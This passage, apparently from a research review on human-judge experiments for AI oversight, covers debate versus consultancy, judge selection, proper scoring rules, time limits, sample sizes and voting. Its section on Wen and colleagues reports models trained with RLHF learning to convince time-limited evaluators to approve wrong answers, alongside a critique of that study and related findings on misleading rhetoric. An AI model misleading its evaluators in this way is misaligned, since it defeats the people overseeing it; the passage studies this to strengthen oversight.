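| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
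| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | about 10 points |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Its advantage over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, only 39.5% of mainstream judges kept it, compared with 60.9% of skeptics. One possible reason is that people who accept mainstream science are more willing to trust an adviser who cites sources, and the consultants also cited sources for false claims.

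The difference between the two groups is uncertain. Debate's advantage was not statistically significant among skeptics (*p* = 0.2), nor was a direct test of whether belief changed that advantage (*p* = 0.13). These results do not show that debate works for mainstream judges and fails for skeptics.

Rahman and colleagues also measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the judge was right, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% would score 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, and consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Judges therefore started out slightly worse than if they had always reported 50%, and only debate made them better than that.

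The comparison between protocols is seriously flawed because the debate judges were a selected group with more practice. All 68 people did consultancy first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges' accuracy before the arguments was only slightly higher, but that measures what they knew about COVID-19, not how well they used arguments.

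Part of debate's 10-point advantage may come from this selection. Comparing the two protocols among the 51 people who did both would remove the effect of selection, but not the effect of practice. The 7-point improvement during debates may also be larger than it would have been with all 68 judges, even though it does not depend on the comparison with consultancy.

### Why prior beliefs need to be measured and balanced

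If judges' prior beliefs are distributed unevenly between protocols, one protocol can seem better even when neither affects accuracy. Suppose that, under either protocol, judges whose beliefs favor the right answer are correct 80% of the time and the others are correct 30% of the time. If 70% of the debate judges but only 50% of the consultancy judges hold the helpful belief, the debate group will score 65% and the consultancy group 55%, a 10-point difference due only to the mix of judges.

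Researchers can prevent this by measuring beliefs before the experiment and randomly assigning half of each belief group to each protocol. They should also choose questions on which each side is right roughly equally often. Otherwise, a protocol that only makes people more confident in what they already think could appear to help one group find the truth.

In addition to a general survey, researchers need each judge's answer and confidence on the actual question. Before seeing any arguments, mainstream judges were only about two to four points more accurate than skeptics, which suggests that broad opinions about vaccines and masks were a poor predictor of whether somebody would judge a specific claim correctly.

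Groups of equal size are useful for comparing judges with different beliefs, but they may not match the mix among real overseers. If the estimates from Rahman and colleagues were exact, debate's advantage would be about 13 points in a workforce with 80% mainstream judges and about 7 points in one with 80% skeptics. Reporting each group's results separately lets readers calculate the advantage for whatever mix they expect.

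### Choosing judges by their record and training them

Self-ratings and general surveys poorly predict how well someone will judge, so researchers need to look at people's past verdicts. The best evidence that this can work comes from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, whose superforecasters kept outperforming their peers for years.

The later years matter because some people will score well by luck in any single round of testing. If 1,000 people guessed the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, about 11 of them would get at least nine right, but those 11 would do no better than anyone else on the next ten. The superforecasters kept their lead, so luck alone cannot explain their success.

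Debate studies have much less evidence of this kind. Michael and colleagues' two best judges made no mistakes in a combined 36 human debates. If each judged 18, a judge with the group's average accuracy of 84% would have about a 4% chance of a perfect record. In a group of 19 people, one or two such records are not very surprising. Retesting the same judges on new debates, with the best and worst mixed together, would show how much of the difference in their accuracy was due to skill.

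Training had lasting benefits for forecasters, but there is a similar gap in the evidence for debate judges. Their practice has ranged from a single round in Liu and colleagues' study to two weeks in Khan and colleagues', but neither study compared trained judges with untrained ones. Liu and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, asking judges to check the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding, as some have proposed for courtroom judges.

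To test training fairly, researchers would train a random half of the candidates and then have everyone judge the same new debates. Some of these debates should cover a subject and use a kind of rhetoric that the training did not include. If the trained judges do better only on familiar material, they may have learned the habits of particular debaters rather than how to judge. Researchers who select or train judges should also report how many candidates they started with, how many they kept and how long the training took, so that readers can tell whether a real employer could do the same.

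Skill at forecasting may not carry over to judging debates, even when it lasts for years. Forecasters can usually look for information wherever they like, and most of what they find was not written to mislead them about the question they are forecasting. A debate judge depends on two debaters, one of whom is choosing evidence to support a wrong answer. Forecasters also find out how they did once the event has happened, whereas overseers may never learn whether a verdict was right. A superforecaster faced with an obfuscated argument might sensibly report a probability near 50% and avoid a confident mistake, but would still not know which debater was honest.

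## Setting pay and time limits

A judge with the right skills may still skim if the pay rewards speed, or guess because time has run out. Yet researchers usually give no reason for the amount they pay, according to *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026), a review of 97 studies in which crowdworkers made decisions with help from AI. Researchers described both base pay and a bonus in 47 of the studies, and mentioned only base pay in most of the rest.

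### What each kind of pay rewards

Flat pay per verdict rewards speed, because a careless verdict earns as much as a careful one and takes less time. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but a judge earns no more for being right.

A bonus for each correct verdict gives judges a reason to look for the right answer, but they may still earn more by rushing. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, crowdworkers earned $0.15 per question and another $0.40 if they were right. A worker who took 90 seconds per question and got 65% right would make $16.40 an hour, while one who guessed after 20 seconds would make about $63 an hour until the questions ran out. The researchers guarded against this by mixing in questions that any attentive reader could answer, and they excluded workers who got fewer than 60% of those right.

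A bonus for the right choice also gives judges no reason to report their confidence honestly. Suppose a judge earns $1 for choosing correctly and believes that answer B is 70% likely to be right. The judge can expect $0.70 from choosing B, whether they claim to be 55% or 99% sure. Paying in proportion to the probability the judge gave the right answer is worse, because the judge then expects to earn the most by claiming 100%.

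A proper scoring rule is a formula under which judges expect the highest score when they report what they really believe. Two common ones are

logarithmic score = log₂(*p*)

quadratic score = 1 − (1 − *p*)²

where *p* is the probability the judge gave to the answer that turns out to be right. The table shows what the judge who believes B is 70% likely can expect from four different reports.

| Reported probability of B | $1 for the right choice | $1 × *p* | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
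|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.78 | −0.91 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.58 | **0.79** | **−0.88** |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 | −1.10 |
| 100% | 0.70 | **0.70** | 0.70 | −∞ |

Judges maximize their expected score by reporting their true belief, whatever it is. If a judge believes that B has probability *q* and reports *r*, the expected quadratic score is 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)². Only the last term depends on the report, so the score is highest when *r* = *q* and that term is zero. The expected logarithmic score, *q* log₂(*r*) + (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *r*), also peaks at *r* = *q*.

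The quadratic and logarithmic scoring rules differ in how they treat extreme errors. The quadratic score lies between 0 and 1, so researchers can pay it out directly in dollars. But if the maximum is $1, a judge whose report is 10 percentage points off their true belief loses only about one cent on average, which is a weak reason to be precise. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so a judge who reports 100% and is wrong loses infinitely many points. Researchers who use it have to stop judges from reporting 0% or 100%, or keep the score separate from pay.

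### Charging the judge for another round

Michael and colleagues kept scores separate from pay and used them only for a leaderboard. Each score was the logarithmic score minus 0.05 for each time the judge chose to continue the debate. The screen showed judges the score they would get if they stopped at their current probabilities and either answer turned out to be correct.

Suppose a judge is 70% sure of B, which gives an expected score of −0.88 for stopping now. The judge thinks the next round is equally likely to raise their confidence to 90% or lower it to 50%. Before the charge, the expected score is −0.47 at 90% and −1 at 50%, which averages −0.73. The charge of 0.05 lowers this to −0.78, which is still better than −0.88, so the judge should continue. If the next round would only move the judge to 75% or 65%, the expected improvement would be less than 0.01, which is smaller than the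 charge, so the judge should stop.

In debates between humans, each round improved the logarithmic score by 0.09 on average, more than the per-round penalty. In consultancies and in debates between AI models, the improvement was 0.01 or less. Judges in those sessions averaged between −1.16 and −1.24, so they would have done better to report 50% at the start and stop, for a score of −1.

The charge might also have encouraged some judges to stop too soon, which contributed to a third of the wrong verdicts in human debates. Michael and colleagues suggested a larger reward for being right as one remedy. They didn't charge the debaters for length, because that would give a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly.

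### Two uses of a time limit

Researchers may limit time to stop a capable person from finishing the task, which creates a gap between judge and AI, or to imitate the haste of real review. A five-minute limit can serve either purpose, but the purpose affects how to interpret the results.

Suppose the answer to a question is in a 3,000-word contract, written plainly enough for anybody to understand. Reading it takes 12 minutes at 250 words a minute. Suppose also that judges working alone are right 55% of the time with a two-minute limit and 95% of the time with the full 12 minutes. A protocol that raises the two-minute score to 80% has saved the judges some reading. That would be valuable to a company with a million contracts to check, but it is weak evidence that the protocol would help an overseer who could not understand the contract at all. By contrast, even half an hour per question with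 web access did not bring GPQA's non-experts up to the experts' accuracy.

To learn why judges do worse than experts, experimenters can measure the judges' unaided accuracy at two or more time limits. If it rises to the experts' level as the limit increases, the judges lacked only time. Experimenters should also give judges in every condition the same total time, since a judge who spends four minutes on a debate could have spent those minutes reading the document.

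A time limit meant to imitate real review should be based on the job it imitates, because review times vary widely. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, note that companies often rely on untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on each rating. The contractors who reviewed code for OpenAI typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

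### Two debate studies in which arguments did not help

A team at New York University ran two early debate experiments in which judges answered questions about a story they could open but had too little time to read properly. In both, professional writers argued for the right answer and for a tempting wrong one, supporting each with short quotations. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a counterargument to each side.

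| | Single-turn study | Two-turn study |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had passed a reading test | 16 freelancers from Upwork, the better half of 32 in a pilot |
| Time per judgment | 90 seconds, plus 30 to submit an answer | 5 minutes |
| Arguments | One for each answer | One for each answer, then a counterargument to each |
| Correct with story and quotations | 72% to 74%, depending on the type of question | 75% |
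| Correct with story, quotations and arguments | 68% to 72% | 73% after the arguments, 72% after the counterarguments |

The arguments did not improve accuracy in either study. The two-turn figures come from rounds with the team's ordinary bonus, and the small drop in accuracy was not statistically significant. Quotations helped in the single-turn study, where workers who had only the story were right 63% to 70% of the time.

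Lack of time is probably not the main reason the arguments failed to help judges. In a pilot for the single-turn study, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds made almost no difference when judges had arguments to read. Workers in the main experiment typically finished in under a minute, and those who took longer were no more accurate on average. Judges in the two-turn study had five minutes and still gained nothing. Half an hour might help, but most judges could have read the story in that time.

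The arguments do not seem to have been especially weak either. Parrish and colleagues rated a sample from 1 to 10 by how much better an argument they could imagine, with higher scores for stronger arguments, and every type averaged above 7. At least 85% of the counterarguments clearly answered the opposing argument. But the raters belonged to the research team. Even a well-written argument may also help a judge less than a debater who can respond to the judge's own confusion.

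Adding a second turn did not help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports that a judge model was equally accurate with one-turn and two-turn debates. Neither experiment tested a debate that the judge could steer and prolong. Michael and colleagues' human debates averaged only 2.7 rounds, so the judge's ability to ask questions may have mattered more than the number of turns.

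Another explanation is that the judges already had most of what a debate can offer. Both studies compared arguments and quotations with quotations alone, and the judges could search the story. In later studies, where judges couldn't see the story, the quotations were part of the debate, so their benefit was counted as a benefit of debate. Some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were matters of interpretation, and both answers were defensible. An experiment with 16 judges could also easily miss a benefit of a few points. The two results are good evidence that written arguments add little for a hurried reader who already has the key passages, but they are weak evidence against debate in general.

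The two-turn study also shows how pay can change a judge's incentive to answer or abstain. Judges moved a slider with seven positions, from complete confidence in one answer to complete confidence in the other, with abstaining in the middle. Under the ordinary bonus, they earned $0.15 for abstaining, and for a fully confident answer they gained $0.60 if right and lost $0.60 if wrong. A judge who was 65% sure could expect about $0.19 from a moderately confident answer, which was more than abstaining earned. Parrish and colleagues later changed the amounts so that the same judge could expect about $0.14 from that answer and would earn $0.20 for abstaining.

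Under the new pay, abstentions rose from 7% or 8% of judgments to between 20% and 26%, but accuracy on the remaining questions did not change significantly. The increase may not be due to pay alone, because the researchers also told judges that abstaining was an important part of the task and would not get them disqualified. Several judges had said that they disliked appearing indecisive.

### Evaluators with three minutes or ten

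Wen and colleagues used time limits to imitate real evaluation. They wanted to know whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings or an automatic imitation of those ratings, makes the model better at a task or only better at convincing people that it is right.

For questions about long passages, the researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, all native English speakers. Each had three minutes to check a model's answer and argument against the passage. For programming problems, they hired 10 computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python. Each had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases. The researchers had started with 45 people for the passages and 20 for the programming problems, and dropped those who did badly in training, for example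 by agreeing blindly with the model or submitting reviews that looked like ChatGPT's.

The reading evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise. The programming evaluators were paid by confidence as well:

| Verdict on the program | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | $9 | $1 |
| 75% confident | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

Wen and colleagues acknowledged that this pay scheme is not a proper scoring rule. They chose it to discourage people from answering "unsure". An evaluator with no idea whether the program works can expect $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75%, and $2 by answering "unsure", so anyone trying to earn as much as possible would always claim 100%. The evaluators still had a reason to pick the right side, so the pay undermines the confidence figures much more than the error rates.

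The table shows how often evaluators approved a wrong answer. Each row compares the model's approval rates before and after training, using only problems that both versions got wrong.

| Task and source of the training reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward learned from judges' verdicts on similar questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward learned from general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
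| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. Evaluators did not put in less effort after the models were trained, since the reading group used the full three minutes both times and the programming group took slightly longer. But because Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, the results don't show how many of these errors a few more minutes would have prevented.

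Later work cast doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran part of the training for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the software had cut off the passages so early that the model couldn't see the information it needed to answer about 86% to 88% of the reading questions. The reward model, which scored the answers in training, never saw the passage. Training under these conditions can teach a model to sound convincing but not to be right. The software also cut short roughly a third of the programming prompts.

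Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the other two experiments or the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues had told them that the reward model's limited information was intentional, because real evaluators cannot check long documents either.

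The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but it doesn't undermine the human measurements. Capable, paid evaluators approved far more wrong answers from a model that had learned to score well with a reward model that had poor information. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some support to the broader concern. In its experiments, RLHF raised evaluators' satisfaction with a model's answers but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

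### Whether money or time makes the difference

Better-paid judges often have more time too, as when Recchia and colleagues moved to longer, better-paid work, so comparisons between studies cannot separate the effects of pay from those of time. Experiments that changed only one of the two are more useful. Most of them studied people who receive advice from an AI rather than judge a debate.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested a bonus on an oversight task at Google DeepMind. Raters from Prolific checked whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Raters in some groups could double their hourly pay by completing at least six ratings and getting at least 80% right. On the examples where the AI fact-checker was least confident, raters without AI help were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it. The difference was not statistically significant,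 though the data are also consistent with a gain of up to about 8 points.

The bonus did not stop raters from trusting the AI's mistaken judgments, although Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which higher pay reduced this kind of error. Raters with the bonus worked more slowly, possibly because of its all-or-nothing threshold. Someone who is right 68% of the time would reach 80% by luck about 38% of the time after six ratings, but only 18% of the time after 20, so doing fewer ratings could improve their chance of earning the bonus. A bonus for each correct rating would avoid this.

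Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, explain why a person may accept an AI's answer even when they would do better alone. Checking takes effort, so a person who only wants to maximize their reward accepts the AI's answer when

*P*(AI right) ≥ *P*(person right) − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose a person would be right 80% of the time and the AI is right 75% of the time. A correct answer earns 6 cents, a wrong one carries no penalty, and the person would give up 1 cent to avoid the effort of working alone. Dividing that 1 cent by the 6-cent reward gives about 17 percentage points, so the person accepts any AI that is right at least 63% of the time. If the reward were 60 cents, the difference would shrink to less than 2 points, and the person would do the work.

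Researchers tested three pay schemes on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images with AI advice. The maximum payout was the same for everyone.

| Pay | Accepted the AI's answer without trying the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 pence for each correct answer | 51% | 64.3% |
| 3 pence, plus 3 for solving any image alone | 13% | 63.2% |
| 3 pence, plus 6 for solving alone where the AI was unsure | 20% | 65.3% |

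Both bonuses greatly reduced deference but barely changed accuracy. When every image carried a bonus, many participants clicked "solve" and then entered the AI's answer, and some said they did this for the money. The targeted bonus worked better where people were more accurate than the AI, raising accuracy there from 50% to 57%. Holstein and colleagues report that even the one-point overall gain was highly significant, but a difference of 0.09 standard deviations between groups of 60 people would normally be far from significant. Their weighting of the data probably made the result look more certain than it is.

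Making a decision feel more important may not help either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people facing higher stakes thought for longer but, if anything, tended to accept more wrong advice.

The evidence on time is thinner and mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants assessed medical images with and without time pressure. Their average reliance on the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under pressure, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to switch to the AI's recommendation when they had more time. Extra time may help judges only if they use it to check evidence rather than reread a persuasive argument.

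*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the effect of giving raters more time as an open question. It also points out that slower raters produce less training data. In 100 hours, a rater could give 2,000 three-minute verdicts but only 600 ten-minute ones, so the longer verdicts would have to be better by enough to make up for the smaller number.

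None of these experiments varied both pay and time for judges of a debate. A direct test would give all judges the same transcripts and randomly assign them to hourly pay with or without a quadratic bonus, and to a limit of five or 20 minutes. If the bonus helped only the judges with 20 minutes, the others had lacked time rather than motivation. If extra time helped only the judges with a bonus, the rest had probably not used it. The researchers should also record how long each judge spends, because a longer limit doesn't affect someone who always stops after one minute.

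## Choosing the number of judges and whether they decide together

With a fixed budget, researchers can ask many people for one verdict each or a few people for many verdicts each. They can also put the same question to several judges and combine their answers by vote or discussion.

### Many judges or many verdicts from each

Liu and colleagues collected 369 verdicts from 369 people, while Khan and colleagues collected 953 from only 21, or about 45 each. Liu's set is smaller but is better evidence about people in general, or at least about people on Prolific. A group of 21 may happen to include several unusually good judges, and collecting more verdicts from the same 21 would not reveal this.

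A small group has the advantage that its members can improve over repeated sessions. Michael and colleagues showed judges the right answer after every debate because they wanted to see how debate works when everyone plays it well, and they could collect only a limited number of debates. Somebody who judges only once can't learn from this feedback. But earlier sessions can contaminate later ones, for example when two questions concern the same story.

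A study of bulk labeling therefore needs many judges. A study of trained specialists can use fewer, but still needs enough to show how much specialists vary.

### How much information repeated verdicts carry

Verdicts from the same judge tend to resemble each other, because a good judge is right more often than average on every question. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

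where *m* is the number of verdicts per judge and *r* is the correlation among one judge's verdicts. If all judges are equally accurate, *r* is 0. If each judge is either always right or always wrong, *r* is 1, and everything after a judge's first verdict is wasted. Dividing the total number of verdicts by the design effect gives the number of independent verdicts that would carry the same information about average accuracy.

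If 30 judges give 20 verdicts each and *r* is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 600 verdicts carry as much information as about 207 independent verdicts. If the judges were right 75% of the time, the 95% margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for 600 independent verdicts. The table shows other ways to collect 600 verdicts with the same correlation.

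| Judges | Verdicts from each | Design effect | Equivalent independent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 1.0 | 600 |
| 60 | 10 | 1.9 | 316 |
| 30 | 20 | 2.9 | 207 |
| 10 | 60 | 6.9 | 87 |

Asking the same judges for more verdicts helps less and less. With *r* at 0.1, 30 judges can't provide more information than 300 independent verdicts would, however many verdicts each judge gives. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives an extreme case, in which a language model rated the same items repeatedly. Ten ratings were worth 1.116 independent ones, and 20 were worth 1.123.

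Researchers can estimate the correlation *r* from a pilot, since it equals the variance of the judges' true accuracies divided by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is their average accuracy. If *p* is 75%, an *r* of 0.1 means that the judges' accuracies have a standard deviation of about 14 points. If the standard deviation were 6 points, *r* would be about 0.02, and 600 verdicts from 30 judges would give about as much precision as 435 independent verdicts.

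The correction matters less when every judge works under both protocols. A generally good judge then raises the scores for both protocols, so most of the effect cancels out in the comparison. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences in how much each judge benefits from debate. The drawback is that practice with one protocol may affect performance with the other.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated the effect of ignoring who gave each rating. They repeatedly sampled real sets of human ratings and compared a good simulated model with one whose answers they had partly randomized. With 5,000 ratings of whether conversations were safe, the *p*-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the analysis ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when it accounted for this. For online comments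 that the same people had rated in batches, accounting for who gave each rating raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500.

### Repeated questions need the same correction

Different judges' verdicts on the same question are also correlated, because some questions are easy and others are misleading. The same formula applies, but *m* is now the number of verdicts per question. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical misinformation, applied the formula to a sample that averaged 48 items per medical question.

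The corrections for judges and questions add together. If the 30 judges all answer the same 20 questions, each question gets 30 verdicts. If the correlation is 0.1 both between verdicts from the same judge and between verdicts on the same question, the design effect is 1 + 1.9 + 2.9 = 5.8, and the 600 verdicts are equivalent to about 103 independent ones.

Liu and colleagues' study needs no correction for repeated judges, but it had about 92 verdicts for each of its four detective stories. The differences in accuracy between the stories imply a correlation of roughly 0.13 between verdicts on the same story, although four stories are too few to estimate it well. At that correlation, the 369 verdicts measure accuracy on detective stories in general about as precisely as 30 independent verdicts would, and adding thousands of judges on the same four stories would hardly help. The estimated effect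 of rhetoric is less affected, because both sides used rhetoric in every story.

When questions have known answers and the aim is to estimate average accuracy, a verdict on a new question usually improves the estimate more than another verdict on an old one. Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, but their raters gave opinions about safety and offensiveness, where disagreement is part of what researchers want to measure.

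### How many verdicts a comparison needs

Suppose the true accuracies are 75% with debate and 65% with consultancy, and different judges use each protocol. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, researchers need about 330 independent verdicts per protocol. With 20 verdicts per judge and a design effect of 2.9, they need about 950 verdicts per protocol, or 48 judges. To detect a difference of 5 points instead of 10, they would need about four times as many judges.

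Few oversight experiments are this large, and many of their null results are therefore uninformative. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) argues that when a study finds no difference, it often had too little data, and the alternatives may not be equally good. It recommends reporting the smallest difference the study could have detected. It also suggests using a pilot to find out whether the full experiment is affordable, since a pilot is usually too small to show which option is better.

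### When a majority beats one judge

*Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025) describes a theorem by the 18th-century French philosopher Condorcet about when voting helps. If independent voters are each right more than half the time, their majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If each is right less than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong.

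For three independent judges who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that all three judges are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority vote is right 64.8% of the time with three judges and 71.0% with seven. If each is right 45% of the time, those figures fall to about 42.5% and 39.2%.

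Shared errors reduce the benefit of adding judges. If three judges always made the same mistakes, their majority would be no better than any one of them. More realistically, some questions invite a common misconception. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time on seven questions in ten and 25% of the time on the other three, which are misleading. Each judge averages 60%, but a panel of three reaches only 63.8%, and no panel can exceed 70%, because the majority of a large panel would be wrong on almost every misleading question. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three language models beat the best single model by only 0.06 points, because the models mostly made the same mistakes.

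A simple majority can also be less accurate than the best judge alone. In an example from Abramowitz and colleagues, three of five independent voters are right 60% of the time, one 70% and one 90%, but a simple majority is right only 82% of the time. The optimal rule weights each vote by log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the voter's accuracy, which here gives the best voter more weight than the other four combined. Experimenters rarely know each judge's accuracy, so they have to estimate it from past verdicts or use a substitute, such as the judge's confidence.

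### A test with 507 people

Carro and colleagues tested voting and discussion, along with debate and consultancy for single judges. They recruited about 690 people through Prolific and kept 507 after exclusions. The study used ten questions on each of ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes.

Participants first chose between two general statements about a topic, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. This showed whether their general belief was right. When one belief was too common in a condition, Carro and colleagues removed some of those responses at random to roughly balance the two beliefs. Participants then answered a specific question, went through a debate or a consultancy, and answered again. Each participant judged only one session.

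Three of the five conditions had a debate but no vote or human discussion. In one of these, the final question was about a different point on the same topic, to test whether the correction carried over. In another, the participant discussed the debate with two language models, each assigned to defend one of the two answers.

| Condition | Judges | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
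|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two language models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The group sizes in the published results add up to 493, not 507. Of the changes in the table, only the 16-point gain in the plain debate condition was significant after correcting for the number of tests (*p* = 0.028).

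That gain is probably larger than the true effect of debate. The 92 judges started at 41.3%, while every other group started at 50% to 52%, and a group that starts low partly by bad luck will tend to improve anyway. Two other groups did exactly the same thing as these judges until discussion began. Across all three groups, which total 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points.

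The smaller gain is still good evidence that the debates helped. Of the judges who started with the wrong answer, 35% switched to the right one, while only 16% of those who started with the right answer abandoned it. If judges had been changing their minds at random, the two rates would have been about the same. But after the debates, judges still chose the wrong one of two possible answers about four times in ten, far more often than Khan and colleagues' trained judges, who could rely on verified quotations.

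### Whether debate beat consultancy

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves human judges' accuracy and consultancy does not. But a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another do not show that the groups differ, so this result does not prove that debate is better. The only direct test they report between human conditions compares the two single-judge versions of debate.

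By a rough calculation from the published figures, final accuracy was 9 points higher in the plain debate condition than in consultancy, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 24. The difference in gains was larger, at 19 points with an interval from about 2 to 36, but it depends on the plain debate group's low starting accuracy. With all 324 debate judges included, the difference in gains is about 13 points, with an interval from about −3 to 28. Debate probably did better, but with 80 people in the consultancy group, the experiment was too small to establish this. It would have needed about 500 people in each condition to reliably detect a 9-point difference in final accuracy.

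The groups also differed in pay, with debate judges earning an average of £16.93 an hour and consultancy judges £11.48. About 60% of the consultancy judges started with the right general belief, compared with 51% of the debate judges, a difference that, if anything, favored consultancy.

In the consultancy condition, 18 of the 80 judges switched from the right answer to the wrong one and 16 switched from wrong to right, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100. In the plain debate condition, accuracy improved, but confidence rose less, from 58 to 68.

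The claim that debate's benefit carries over to related questions has a similar weakness. Judges in the two single-judge debate conditions were almost equally accurate, but the interval for the difference was −15 to 13 points. Accuracy on the related questions was also not significantly better than guessing, so the benefit may have carried over completely or not at all.

### Voting gains and their arithmetic

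After their experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. With a simple majority, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant, and weighted voting had the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

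These 19-point gains are larger than the gain for individual judges partly because majority voting lowers accuracy that is below 50% and raises accuracy that is above it. If individuals improve from 45% to 60%, a gain of 15 points, then by Condorcet's formula a majority of three improves from 42.5% to 64.8%, a gain of 22. The relevant comparison for an experimenter is between a panel and a single judge after the same debate. Here the panel's advantage was a few points, about what the formula predicts.

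The evidence for weighting votes by confidence is weaker still. After the debate, weighted voting gave the right answer for 47 of the 72 groups, only two more than simple voting. Weighting may help because confident judges were more accurate. Among people in the debate and deliberation conditions, accuracy was 61.3% overall, 74.0% for those with a confidence of at least 75, and 75.0% for those with at least 85, though only 27.6% of the judges were in that last category. Liu and colleagues found no such relationship, so researchers should check that confidence predicts accuracy on their own task before using it as a weight.

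The mix of beliefs affected accuracy much more than the weighting did. Under simple voting, groups in which most members started with the right general belief were correct 83.3% of the time after the debate, compared with 41.7% for groups in which most started with the wrong one. Three people with the same misconception are unlikely to correct each other, so a panel should include people with different beliefs.

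### Why discussion added little

Discussion could improve on a vote if judges notice different things, but it could also spread a confident judge's mistake. In the human groups, two to four judges talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes while one of the researchers kept the conversation going. Six people switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, so accuracy barely changed, but confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the conversations with two language models, nine people switched to the right answer and six to the wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance.

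The null result for human discussion makes an average gain of more than about 5 points unlikely for conversations of this kind, because so few people changed their answers. One likely reason discussion didn't measurably help is that everyone in a room had read the same debate of about 600 words, so they had little new information to share. Judges who had each checked different sources, or questioned the debaters separately, might have gained more from discussion. Carro and colleagues cite an earlier study by Navajas and colleagues in which even one-minute discussions improved small groups' accuracy.

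Researchers who want to test discussion should record each judge's answer and confidence before it starts. Without this record, they can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of voting, and the confidence judges gain from talking may give mistaken judges more weight.

Whether a panel is worthwhile depends on how the verdicts will be used. Three judges can label three different questions in the time they would take to label one together. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they worry mainly about systematic ones, such as errors caused by arguments that exploit human biases. Voting reduces random errors but leaves the shared ones, so for training data it may be better to use the judges' time to label more questions. A panel is more useful when a single decision matters a great deal and a mistake can't be averaged out later.

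## Checking that judges do more than defer to the model

Judges who defer accept the model's answer without checking it themselves. If the model is usually right, they will score well and may seem to be overseeing it, even though they catch none of its mistakes. The chat experiment by Bowman and colleagues, the first test of sandwiching, shows how hard it is to tell deference from checking.

### The first sandwiching experiment

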